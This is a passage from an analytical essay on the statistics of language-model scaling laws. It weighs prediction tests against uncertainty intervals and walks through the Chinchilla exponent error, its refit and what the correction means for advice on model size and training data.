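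The fourth plan may be the best defence of training each model once. It includes no repeated runs, yet its interval is almost as narrow as the one from repeats, and it costs slightly less. Several models of nearly the same size work much like replicates, because the trend barely changes between them and most of the scatter must be noise. They also provide some evidence about the shape of the curve. Researchers with dozens of small runs, each with a different size or data budget, can therefore estimate their uncertainty quite well without repeats, but four or five runs are too few for this.

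This plan doesn't measure the noise separately, which makes it harder to tell whether an error comes from noise or from a poor equation. The OpenEuroLLM researchers had good reason to blame the equation for their forecast error because they had measured the noise by training one small model five times.

That study also includes an example of a fit averaging out noise. The researchers searched for the best batch size for a model with 50 million parameters, using four different seeds. Picking the run with the lowest loss gave 32 for two of the seeds and 64 for the other two. Fitting a smooth surface to all the runs for each seed and taking its lowest point reduced the standard deviation across seeds from 18.5 to 6.6.

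The example supports the averaging premise, but it also shows that small noise can have large effects. A spread of a few thousandths in the loss doubled the apparent best batch size, because the loss hardly changes near its minimum. The same problem can arise in any search for the best setting, including the best model size for a given amount of compute.

Averaging also works only if the errors in different runs are independent. Apart from the tests of noise, the OpenEuroLLM runs all used the same initial seed and the same order of data. This can make comparisons between settings fairer. But if that order was slightly lucky, it may have lowered the loss in many runs at once, and neither more runs nor a bootstrap would reveal it. Averaging also does little about noise in the largest run, which has the most influence on the forecast.

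### What noise does to exponents and task scores

Small noise in the loss can still matter if the result depends on a small difference between exponents. In the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, 2 percent noise in the loss gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. Their exponents are mostly near 0.28, so the uncertainty is about 7 percent.

An exponent of 0.28 means that halving the loss takes about 12 times as much data, if data is what limits the model. If the exponent has a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95 percent range is about 9 to 18 times as much. A planner who saw only "0.28" would not know the range was that wide.

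In their tests of architecture, data filtering and artificial noise, Bansal and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.285, 0.278 and 0.296. These differences are well within the simulated uncertainty, which fits their conclusion that such changes barely affect the exponent. When a machine had written the source sentences in the training data, the exponent was 0.198, compared with 0.271 for ordinary data. The difference of 0.073 is larger than the 0.055 needed to pass the usual 95 percent test. Each exponent was fitted jointly to several curves, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller than the simulated one, and the evidence that machine-written data changes the exponent is probably stronger.

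But the result depends heavily on the assumed noise of 2 percent. The fitted curves in that paper run from a loss of about 2 down to about 0.9. If the noise were 0.003, as Ghorbani and colleagues found, it would be at most about 0.3 percent of the loss, and the standard deviation of the exponent would be about 0.003. Almost any difference worth reporting would then stand out. So the simulation is not strong evidence that seed noise makes exponents unreliable in general. It shows that the exponent's standard deviation can change by a factor of six or more depending on the noise level, which could be measured with a few repeat runs that take little compute.

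The premise that noise is small is much weaker for task scores, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. Loss is averaged over a lot of text, so small random differences on individual tokens mostly cancel. But a test may have only a hundred questions, each marked right or wrong. Chen and colleagues, for example, used 100 questions from each category of one benchmark. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are so near the limit of a model's ability that the seed effectively decides each one by a coin flip. The score would then have a standard deviation of more than 2 percentage points between seeds, even if the loss were the same to two decimal places.

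A 2025 paper by Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that on some tasks, models trained with different seeds fall into two groups, one that has learned the skill and one that hasn't. As models get larger, the share that has learned it rises gradually. But someone who trains one model at each size could see a sudden leap with one set of seeds and steady improvement with another. They could then mistake a leap that was partly luck for an effect of reaching a particular size. Averaging over seeds doesn't fully solve this, because the average may be a score that almost no model gets. A researcher would need enough runs to see both groups.

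Training each model once is easiest to defend when the study predicts loss, includes many small runs, and the budget is needed for a larger run. It is hardest to defend when the study has only a few runs or predicts task scores.

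## The case for judging a scaling law by its predictions

A laboratory that trains a larger model instead of repeating small runs can check its forecast against the result. Some researchers think they can learn more about a law from this test than from an interval around its exponent. Bryant and Liu call extrapolation the main practical use of a scaling law, and they test their own equation on high-compute and high-data runs that they kept out of the fit.

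### Early arguments and the GPT-4 forecast

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, objected that papers generally reported the constants that best fit their runs and rarely checked how well those constants extrapolated. Their main example is an image classifier whose error falls as it sees more training images. They fitted a power law with a floor to the results up to 500 million images. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 produced nearly the same curve over that range. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 best predicted the error between one and two billion images. Halving the error above the floor takes about 18 times as many images with an exponent of 0.24 and about 6 times as many with 0.40.

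This is good evidence against trusting the best fit, but weaker evidence against intervals. If such different exponents fit almost equally well, an interval that allowed for uncertainty in the floor would probably have been wide enough to show that the best fit was unreliable. Because 0.40 was chosen using the test data, it would take still larger runs to show that it forecasts well. In their main comparison, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested four equations on about 90 tasks by fitting the lower half of each learning curve and predicting the upper half. This extrapolates by at most a factor of two, much less than a laboratory planning a large model needs.

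The next year, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presented a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate but gives neither an error figure nor an interval. It also omits the model's size and training compute, so outsiders can check the claim only by looking at a graph.

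OpenAI also registered forecasts of GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

### Delphi and other recent tests

More recent tests have been easier to check. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, built Delphi, a set of 88 models that share a training recipe. Will Held and the Marin community described it in a 2026 post, "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". The largest model had 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOP to train, and a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2 percent of its final loss, according to a model card for the set, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

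*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports that the 81 small runs used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP each. The seven large runs were three seeds at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23, which is 333 times the compute of the largest small run. The Delphi team's forecasts for the seven large runs missed by 0.018 on average. A plain Chinchilla equation fitted to the same 81 small runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much.

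The comparison shows why a prediction test is valuable, since it exposed a large difference between two ways of using similar data. But it also makes the 0.2 percent result look a little lucky. At a loss between 2 and 2.5, 0.2 percent is 0.004 to 0.005, about a quarter of the team's average error. If both figures refer to the same measure of loss, the forecast was more accurate at the longest distance than at the shorter ones, and one would normally expect the opposite.

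Scaling laws can also extrapolate accurately in fields other than language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to models of particle-physics data, using budgets of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The researchers then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times that compute. The average prediction error was 0.26 percent, and the largest was 0.66 percent.

Each of these studies tests one method in one setting. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares several methods, for both language models and models that match images with text. It pairs different ways of choosing the small runs with different equations, then tests forecasts at 20 times the largest compute used in the fit. No combination was best on both benchmarks. For example, when an adaptive search chose the runs, the Chinchilla equation predicted loss much better than a simpler power law for the image-and-text models, but the power law did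 better for the language models.

*ScAn-Bench* repeats each experiment with ten seeds, but the seeds change which runs the search tries, not the random variation in training. The "measured" losses are also estimates. The researchers trained over 1,000 models for each benchmark, then used a separate predictor to fill in the results of configurations they hadn't trained. The predictor's typical error on test data was 0.27 for language models, far larger than Delphi's forecast errors if both are in the same units. Many of those configurations had poor settings, so the error may be smaller near the best loss. The benchmark is good evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the setting, but it can't show how accurate any of them would be on a real run.

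### Errors that an interval can miss

The best argument for prediction tests is that most intervals describe scatter. If the fitting method is wrong in the same way every time, the results can agree closely with each other and still be wrong. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show how this happens in one of the most common methods of finding the best model size. It has three steps:

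1. Choose several compute budgets, and at each one train models of different sizes, with less data for the larger ones.
2. For each budget, plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size.
3. Draw a straight line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes and extend it to the budget of the planned model.

The trouble starts in the second step, because the true curve isn't a parabola. Write w for the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size at that budget. If the Chinchilla equation is exactly right, the loss at fixed compute is

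L = E + k(e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β)

where k depends on the budget. Near the best size, this is approximately

L ≈ constant + k[(α + β)w²/2 + (β² − α²)w³/6]

The w² term is a parabola centred on the best size. The w³ term makes one side of the curve steeper than the other, and it vanishes only if α and β are equal. A parabola is symmetric, so fitting one to a lopsided curve moves the parabola's lowest point toward the shallower side.

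Czech and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with no noise. They used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 15 model sizes at each, and took α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 from the Chinchilla paper. When the sizes ranged from 1/16 to 16 times the best size, the method underestimated the optimal amount of data by 5.1 percent. When they ranged only from half to twice the best size, the error was 0.3 percent. With α three times as large as β, the wider range gave an error of 23 percent.

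The budget changes k but not the shape of the curve, so the parabola misses the best model size by the same factor at every budget. The five estimates therefore lie exactly on a straight line parallel to the true one. That line gives the correct exponent but the wrong model size for all five budgets. A textbook interval around it would have zero width, because the points don't scatter, and would exclude the true best size each time.

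Another bias comes from where researchers place their runs. They don't know the best size in advance, so they may sample mostly on one side of it. If they are off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again correct but the recommended sizes are wrong. If the sampling moves further off-centre as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too. In simulations that combined lopsided curves with off-centre sampling, the error in the recommended amount of data reached about 35 percent.

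It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 scaling runs off Meta's published graph and fitted them with both the parabola method and the whole Chinchilla equation. At Llama 3's budget, the parabola method recommended about 60 percent more data. They estimate that following that recommendation would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. But when they simulated the biases on a noiseless version of the Llama 3 law, the waste was only 0.2 percent, so most of the gap seems to come from other features of the real runs. Removing off-centre points and budgets with nearly flat curves eliminated almost all of the gap. The estimates also assume that the Chinchilla equation is correct.

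A prediction test might not have revealed this mistake either. Because loss changes so little near the best model size, a 60 percent error in the amount of data wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute. In the five-run example from the first section, wasting that much compute at 10^24 FLOP would raise the loss by about 0.002, which is less than most estimates of seed noise. A laboratory could forecast its final loss almost perfectly and still train a model of the wrong size. To find out, it would have to train models of several sizes at the large scale, which scaling laws are meant to avoid.

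Prediction tests are better at exposing a poor equation. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) refits the Chinchilla runs using only models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the loss of 23 larger ones. The average error was 1.34 percent for a power law and 0.79 percent for an equation with extra curvature. *ScAn-Bench* reports a more serious failure, in which the Chinchilla equation gave the wrong size for image-and-text models because the usual formula for compute, 6ND, doesn't hold for them.

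Forecasts can also be more stable than the constants behind them. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), raising the largest model in the fit from 100 million to 190 million parameters moved an exponent from 0.35 to 0.49, but the typical error on larger models barely changed, from 5.0 to 5.7 percent. Someone who only wants to forecast the loss could reasonably ignore the exponent. But at a loss of 2.5, a 5 percent error is more than 0.1, so the test may be too coarse to determine which exponent is better, and the choice could matter a lot in longer extrapolations.

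### How much a successful forecast proves

One accurate forecast is only one observation. A method whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent would still land within 0.2 percent of the truth about one time in six. Defenders of prediction tests can reply that an interval calculated from small runs uses no observations at the large scale. They can also test several large runs, as the Delphi and particle-physics teams did. Five forecasts from the same method would all land within 0.66 percent only about 3 percent of the time if their errors were independent. But forecasts from a single fitted law share some of their errors, so five successes are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

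Failures may also go unpublished. If ten laboratories each used the 1 percent method once, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one came within 0.2 percent of the actual result. If only that laboratory published, readers would think the method was far better than it is. OpenAI did report its miss on the easiest programming problems, but nobody outside the company knows whether it made other forecasts. This is less of a problem for open projects, because outsiders can score forecasts that the project itself might not advertise.

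It also matters when researchers make the forecast. Someone who already knows the result can try several equations or drop inconvenient runs until the "prediction" works, often without meaning to cheat. Li and Liu's results illustrate the risk. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting values in tables, to correct a Chinchilla fit to the small Delphi runs. On the seven large runs, whose results were already known, it missed by 0.009, half the error of the Delphi team's forecasts. They then tried TabPFN on a 535-billion-parameter Marin model that was still training. Given only the smaller runs, it missed by 0.079, while Marin's official scaling law missed by 0.058. The earlier success was a poor guide to this result, though hindsight may not explain the reversal, because the second task was different and had only four smaller runs to learn from.

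Registering a forecast in advance removes most of this problem, although it leaves open how large a miss would count against the law. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that Marin had registered a loss of 2.252 for another large model and that the finished run had a lower loss. That is good for the model, but it is still an error of unstated size in the scaling law's forecast. A prediction interval would have let readers tell whether the result was within the expected range.

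An accurate prediction at one scale doesn't limit the error at the next, and neither does an uncertainty interval if the trend changes. TabPFN missed the Delphi runs by 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP and by 0.006 at 10^22, but by 0.032 at 10^23. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which fits more than 1,000 laws to results from 485 models, finds that estimates are generally most accurate when they come from models similar in size to the one being predicted. Even within the tested range, an average can hide larger errors. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla equation missed 112 high-compute runs by a little over 2 percent on average, but by 3.47 percent for models trained with close to the best ratio of data to size, which are the runs a planner would care about most.

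A good forecast of loss is also little help in predicting particular abilities. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi models to predict scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The largest model solved 25.9 percent of the problems. A standard scaling law fitted to models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP predicted 13 percentage points less, and including models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP improved the forecast by only one point. The small models solve almost none of the problems, so their scores reveal very little about the trend. Van Adrichem and colleagues got within 3 points by giving the models hints, which allowed the small models to solve some of the problems.

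### Checking whether intervals are right

Researchers can combine intervals with prediction tests by publishing a range with each forecast and later counting how many results fall inside. If the ranges are well calibrated, about 80 percent of results should fall inside the 80 percent ranges. The proportion that falls inside, called coverage, tests the intervals and reflects any systematic error that their formula left out.

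In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) checked the prediction ranges of NeuNeu, a small neural network that uses the first 20 percent of a training run to predict the model's later accuracy on 66 benchmarks. NeuNeu learns its ranges from past runs. When it learns the upper end of its 80 percent band, a result above that line is penalized nine times as heavily as a result the same distance below it, so the total penalty is lowest when about 10 percent of results land above the line. On test runs, the band contained 77.6 percent of results, so it was slightly too narrow.

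This is a good result, with some limits. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on many benchmarks and checkpoints, but the data came from only 18 training runs, and prediction errors within a run tend to occur together. An overall figure near 80 percent could also combine ranges that are too wide for familiar models with ranges that are too narrow for new ones. And NeuNeu requires data from part of a run, so it can't help a laboratory decide whether to start one.

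Another weakness of coverage is that it is hard to estimate from a single run, as Li and Liu's forecast for the 535-billion-parameter run shows. On 25 August 2026 they saved a forecast based on four smaller runs and the first 3.84 percent of the large one. Over the next month, all 14 new measurements fell inside its 90 percent ranges. Marin's official law had no ranges to check. But the 14 measurements came from one run, so they were not independent, and even 14 independent successes would be compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 80 to 100 percent. The forecast was also loosely registered, because Li and Liu relied on a timestamp in their own version-control system and settled the scoring rules after the first two results had arrived.

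A method can also achieve high coverage by giving very wide ranges. Li and Liu gave a range of 1.850 to 2.455 for the final loss. The run had already reached a loss of 2.2525 when it was marked as crashed in the public log, with less than 15 percent of training complete. A range that extends well above a loss reached so early is of little use for planning, even if the final loss falls within it. A fair comparison between methods has to consider width as well as coverage.

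The larger difficulty is that measuring how often results fall inside an 80 percent range, to within 10 percentage points, would take about 64 independent forecasts. No laboratory trains that many models at its largest scale. Researchers can test a method on runs they already have by hiding one compute budget at a time and predicting it from the others, but this can make the method look too accurate. When Li and Liu did this with the 81 small Delphi runs, the average error was 0.0044, about a seventh of the error they later found at 10^23 FLOP. Ranges based on the errors from the small runs would have been much too narrow for the largest model.

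## The case for publishing intervals, and the Chinchilla correction

A laboratory can check a forecast only after it has paid for the large run. Critics of bare point estimates want to know beforehand how far off the forecast might be, and they argue that the small runs already provide much of that information at almost no extra cost. Reporting only one fitted curve also leaves out others that fit the runs about as well, some of which would lead the laboratory to build a different model.

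### What existing runs can reveal

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier forecasts of benchmark scores as point predictions "lacking any quantification of uncertainty". Its method gives 95 percent prediction intervals for models' scores on two public leaderboards, and nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but those for two of the tests, GPQA and MuSR, were wide, which a planner would want to know before relying on a forecast for either. A better fit would not have narrowed these intervals much, because their width came mostly from variation in the scores themselves.

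An interval can also keep readers from mistaking an imprecise estimate for a contradictory one. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) uses eight models from Pythia, an open family of language models, to estimate the best ratio of training data to model size. The estimate is 60 tokens per parameter, with a standard deviation of 38 over 1,000 bootstrap draws. That is roughly compatible with the usual advice of about 20, though someone who saw only the 60 might think the two conflicted. The estimate is still too imprecise to be much use for planning. Two other constants calculated from the same fits have uncertainties of only 8 and 10 percent, so a reader couldn't have guessed from them how uncertain the ratio was.

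Variation in a fitted exponent can be evidence against the equation being fitted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small models to predict random walks on a network of points. They fitted a separate curve at each data budget, put a bootstrap interval on each exponent, and reported how much the exponents varied between budgets. The exponent for model size averaged 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Under the Chinchilla equation it should be the same at every data budget, so variation beyond the fitting error would count against the equation. A single exponent fitted to all the runs would have hidden this variation. The researchers argue that the Chinchilla equation often fits much worse than the alternatives, for both language and random walks.

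Researchers can also compute a prediction interval from existing runs, but they need more than the bootstrap. Bryant and Liu use conformal prediction. They sort the runs along the axis they want to extrapolate, such as compute, and set the interval's width from the logarithmic errors of predictions along that axis. This assumes that the new forecast will have errors like the old ones, which the Delphi results suggest is doubtful for forecasts far beyond the data.

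### Three estimates of one exponent

The best-known dispute over an interval concerns the Chinchilla paper. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a, which says how fast the best model size grows with compute, in three ways:

| Method | Estimate of a | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| Parabolas | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Full equation | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |

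For the training-curve method, the Chinchilla paper found which model had reached the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The parabola method used runs at nine fixed compute budgets, and it has a bias of its own. For the equation method, the paper calculated a from the equation's two fitted exponents.

The equation method's interval is very narrow. Gopher, the model Chinchilla was meant to improve on, had a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, 192 times the largest of the nine budgets. If forecasts for Gopher's budget start from the same model size at that largest budget, the ends of the parabola interval give sizes that differ by 46 percent, compared with half a percent for the equation interval. It would be surprising if a few hundred small runs could determine the best size of a much larger model that precisely.

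The printed table has other signs of problems. The estimate of 0.46 lies outside its own interval, and rounding doesn't explain this, because the unrounded constants give 0.456, which also lies outside it. The exponent for data, b, must equal 1 − a under this method, so its interval should have been 0.545 to 0.546, but the table gives 0.542 to 0.543.

The interval also doesn't overlap with either of the others. Taken at face value, the equation method disagrees with the other two, yet Hoffmann and colleagues described the three as giving comparable predictions. They explained the lower estimate by saying that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, and that their fitting procedure gave more weight to the high-compute runs because it treated many of the smaller ones as outliers.

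### The refit

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, tested the equation method on runs they recovered from one of the paper's graphs. The graph was a vector file, which stores the coordinates of each point. A point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 245 points, set aside five outliers and refitted the equation to the other 240. They found the original constants to more decimal places in comments in the paper's source file.

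| Constant | Original, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

The standard error of B is more than half of B, but the standard error of a is only 3.5 percent of a. B and β can rise together and leave the data term B/D^β almost unchanged over the range of the runs, so the data determine that term much better than either constant. A reader who sees B printed to four digits without its standard error could easily mistake it for a precise measurement.

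A standard error of 0.018 corresponds to an 80 percent interval about 0.046 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues round this to 0.05, or 50 times the published width of 0.001. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs:

240 × 50² = 600,000

The original researchers had a little over 400 runs. (At one point the replication prints the multiplier as 2,116, which is 46² and would give about 508,000 runs.) The calculation also depends on how the published endpoints were rounded, since the true width could have been anything up to nearly 0.002, but even that width would require about 130,000 runs.

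Hoffmann and colleagues also sampled differently from the replication team, refitting the law to samples containing 80 percent of their data. They don't specify whether a run could appear twice in a sample. If it couldn't, the spread would be only about half that of an ordinary bootstrap. They also had more runs than the 240 in the replication, which should narrow the interval by about another quarter. Together these differences would reduce the expected width from 0.046 to about 0.018, which is still 18 times the width they published.

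Reading data off a graph might have made the new interval too wide. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so Besiroglu and colleagues could recover each loss only to within about 0.01, which is larger than the seed noise in several studies. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, largely answered this objection. They wrote software that decodes vector graphs automatically and applied it to a different graph in the Chinchilla paper, which shows loss by height instead of colour. The 115 runs they recovered gave an interval about 0.045 wide, centred near 0.50.

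This is good evidence that the wide interval comes from the runs and not from the colour scale, though it isn't new experimental evidence, since the runs come from the same study. The close match in width is also partly luck. With fewer than half as many runs, Sun and Xiao should have found an interval about 45 percent wider, other things being equal. More accurate losses may have narrowed it, and so may their use of the original authors' sampling procedure.

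### Why the published interval was so narrow

Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, explained the error after Besiroglu and colleagues released the first version of their paper. The Chinchilla team had fitted the equation with an optimizer, a program that adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the fitting loss, which measures how far the curve is from the runs. They had averaged this loss over the runs instead of summing it.

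Averaging the fitting loss doesn't change which constants are best, but it makes every improvement several hundred times smaller. An optimizer usually stops when a further step would improve the loss too little. Even before averaging, a run whose loss the curve misses by 1 percent adds only about 0.00001 under the paper's settings. The optimizer therefore stopped before it reached the best constants.

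The optimizer also barely moved from its starting values in every bootstrap refit, so the refits produced similar estimates regardless of the data they used. The published interval therefore mostly measured how little the optimizer had moved.

Sun and Xiao suggest a somewhat different cause. They reproduced a very narrow interval by starting each refit from the constants fitted to the full data set, a common shortcut, instead of running a new search each time. In both accounts the refits stay too close to their starting values, and both could be partly right. Borgeaud's account deserves more weight because it comes from someone who worked on the original analysis, while Sun and Xiao show only that a different procedure can produce a similarly narrow interval.

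Early stopping affected the point estimate too. The original value of 0.456 is about three standard errors below the refit's 0.513. If the researchers had corrected only the width of their 80 percent interval, it would have run from about 0.43 to 0.48 and still missed the refitted value. With the estimate corrected too, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.54 and overlaps with those from the training curves and the parabolas. An accurate interval would therefore have shown that the three methods agreed.

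### What the correction does to the advice

Few laboratories care about a for its own sake. They want to know how large a model to train and on how much data. For a given compute budget C, the Chinchilla equation gives the best model size as

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^a

and the best amount of data as D = C/(6N). The next table applies these formulas to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Its values are a fresh calculation from the printed constants and do not appear in either paper.

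| Constants | Best model size | Best amount of data | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | 72 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion tokens | 18 |
| Original, unrounded | 40 billion parameters | 2.4 trillion tokens | 59 |
| Original, rounded as published | 32 billion parameters | 3.0 trillion tokens | 93 |

Besiroglu and colleagues report about 20 tokens per parameter for the refit and about 70 for the original. These figures probably differ from the table's because the ratio changes with compute. The unrounded original constants give a ratio of 70 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times Gopher's budget, and the refit gives 20 at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

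Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. The equation raises the amount of data to this power, so for 100 billion tokens the rounding makes the data term 13 percent larger. That adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, more than ten times the seed noise in some studies. Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit that Besiroglu and colleagues first noticed. Early stopping, however, had a larger effect on the recommended ratio. It roughly tripled the ratio, from 18 to 59, and rounding then raised it by another 57 percent.

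Following the wrong advice would have been moderately wasteful. If the refit is correct, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would have a loss only 0.003 above the best possible for that budget, and a laboratory could have reached the same loss with about 11 percent less compute. For the rounded constants, the loss is 0.007 above the best possible, and the wasted compute is about 20 percent. That much compute is worth a lot of money at the scale of a leading model, but a loss difference of 0.003 is about the size of seed noise, so a prediction test would probably have missed the mistake.

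The correct interval is wide enough to matter for later models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. If a is off by 0.023, half the width of the 80 percent interval, extrapolating across a 100,000-fold increase in compute changes the recommended ratio by a factor of 1.7, and errors in the other constants add to this.

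The refit's best estimate at 10^26 FLOP is about 16 tokens per parameter. Training at that ratio would waste roughly 15 percent of the compute if the true optimum were 4, and roughly 7 percent if it were 40. These estimates assume that the exponents stay near their refitted values. A laboratory needs to know the range of plausible ratios to decide whether a few more medium-sized runs would be worth the money.

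### Different curves that fit equally well

The bootstrap measures how much the best-fitting curve changes when the data change. Mlodozeniec and Frei kept the data fixed and asked how different two curves can be when both fit well. They used four sets of runs: 149 by researchers at Apple, the 81 small Delphi runs, and 123 Chinchilla runs and 133 Llama 3 runs whose values others had read off graphs.

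They fitted the Chinchilla equation to each set by the standard procedure, which starts an optimizer from 3,125 combinations of constants and keeps the best result. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and gave the highest or lowest forecast at 300 times the largest training compute. All the forecasts assumed 20 tokens per parameter. These extreme curves gave the 14-fold to 146-fold differences in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

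This would alarm someone planning a very large training run, because the standard procedure gives no reason to prefer either curve. The search might have missed some curves, so the true extremes could be further apart.

But the range has no probability attached to it, because it includes every curve that does at least as well as the one the standard procedure found. A poor optimizer widens the range because more curves can match or beat its result. A perfect optimizer would normally leave only one curve and no range, even if the data were very noisy.

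The threshold varied widely between data sets. The standard curve's fitting loss was 2 percent above the minimum on one and 180 percent above it on another. With more than a hundred runs and independent errors, a proper confidence interval would clearly exclude a curve 180 percent above the minimum, so at least one of the ranges probably overstates the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei also averaged the fitting loss and left the optimizer on its default settings, so the optimizer may have stopped early for much the same reason as in the Chinchilla paper.

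They tested this problem on ten simulated runs with 2 percent noise, using a method that bounds how far a fit can be from the best one. The method divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting loss that any constants in each box could achieve. It discards a box if that loss is higher than the loss of a fit already found, and splits the remaining boxes until little uncertainty is left. Two curves with fitting losses within 1 percent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach a target loss, at 300 times the largest run.

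Ten noisy runs can't distinguish between fits that close, so a proper interval would have been even wider here. The example shows that better optimization doesn't always remove the ambiguity, but not how often the ambiguity remains, because the researchers gave the simulated trend a bend so that several curves would fit it well. The calculation also supports the critics' point about computing time, since the whole range of forecasts took about two minutes on 60 processor cores. However, that was for a law with three constants. The same guarantee for the five-constant Chinchilla equation was beyond the researchers' computing budget at the precision they needed.

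The result for the Delphi runs agrees with what happened when Marin trained the larger models. A plain Chinchilla equation fitted to the same runs did far worse than the team's own forecasts. The small runs were compatible with very different extrapolations, so the forecast depended on the choice of method. With a range of near-equal fits, forecasters would have had advance warning about the plain equation, though they still would not have known which curve to trust.

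These curves all use the same form of equation, and changing that form can change the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters even more. *Skaling* shows this by extrapolating to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times beyond its data. At that scale, the Chinchilla equation gives a ratio of about 380. A rival equation gives 20 to 40, as do two methods that estimate the trade-off between size and data without assuming a particular loss equation. A bootstrap interval around 380 could be reassuringly narrow and still exclude the 20 to 40 range. The agreement among the other methods is not conclusive either, because the last two still use a power law to extrapolate the ratio.

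### What survived the correction

Defenders of point estimates can reply that the Chinchilla paper's main advice was right. The paper recommended increasing model size and data at about the same rate, which means an exponent near 0.5. The refit moved the equation method's estimate from 0.456 to 0.513, closer to equal scaling and to the other two methods' estimates. Sun and Xiao also say that their reanalysis does not change this finding.

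*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different kind of error, in the reported model sizes, would change Chinchilla's advice on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. A standard formula for calculating size from a model's published dimensions disagreed with the size printed in the Chinchilla paper for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. A modified formula matched the printed size for 44 of the 50. The researchers refitted the scaling law with the printed sizes and with those from each formula, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter in all three fits.

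They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the ratio's value but kept it constant across compute budgets. Random errors mainly widened the intervals. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model did more harm, because it changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones. As the added amount went from about −40 million to +40 million parameters, the exponent α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays near 0.366, this moves a from about 0.65 to 0.43, far more than the refit's interval allows for.

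That is an extreme test, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters. But researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the model can process. Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce the gap between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's by changing what they counted. A bootstrap interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because every resample uses the same definition of size.

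Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. Their evidence is convincing with regard to the discrepancies they found in the model sizes, but weaker as support for relying on Chinchilla in general. They used the replication's fitting code, so their result does not independently confirm the ratio. They also caution that uncertainty makes it hard to draw strong conclusions about how the ratio changes with compute, which a laboratory needs to know when planning a much larger model.

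The decision to train Chinchilla was also a good one, partly because the researchers did not act on their narrowest interval. They used all three methods to put the best size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and chose 70 billion for reasons that included computational efficiency. The refit gives 72 billion, so the disagreement between methods was a better guide to their uncertainty than the bootstrap. If they had trusted the equation method as much as its narrow interval seemed to justify, they would have trained a 40-billion-parameter model.

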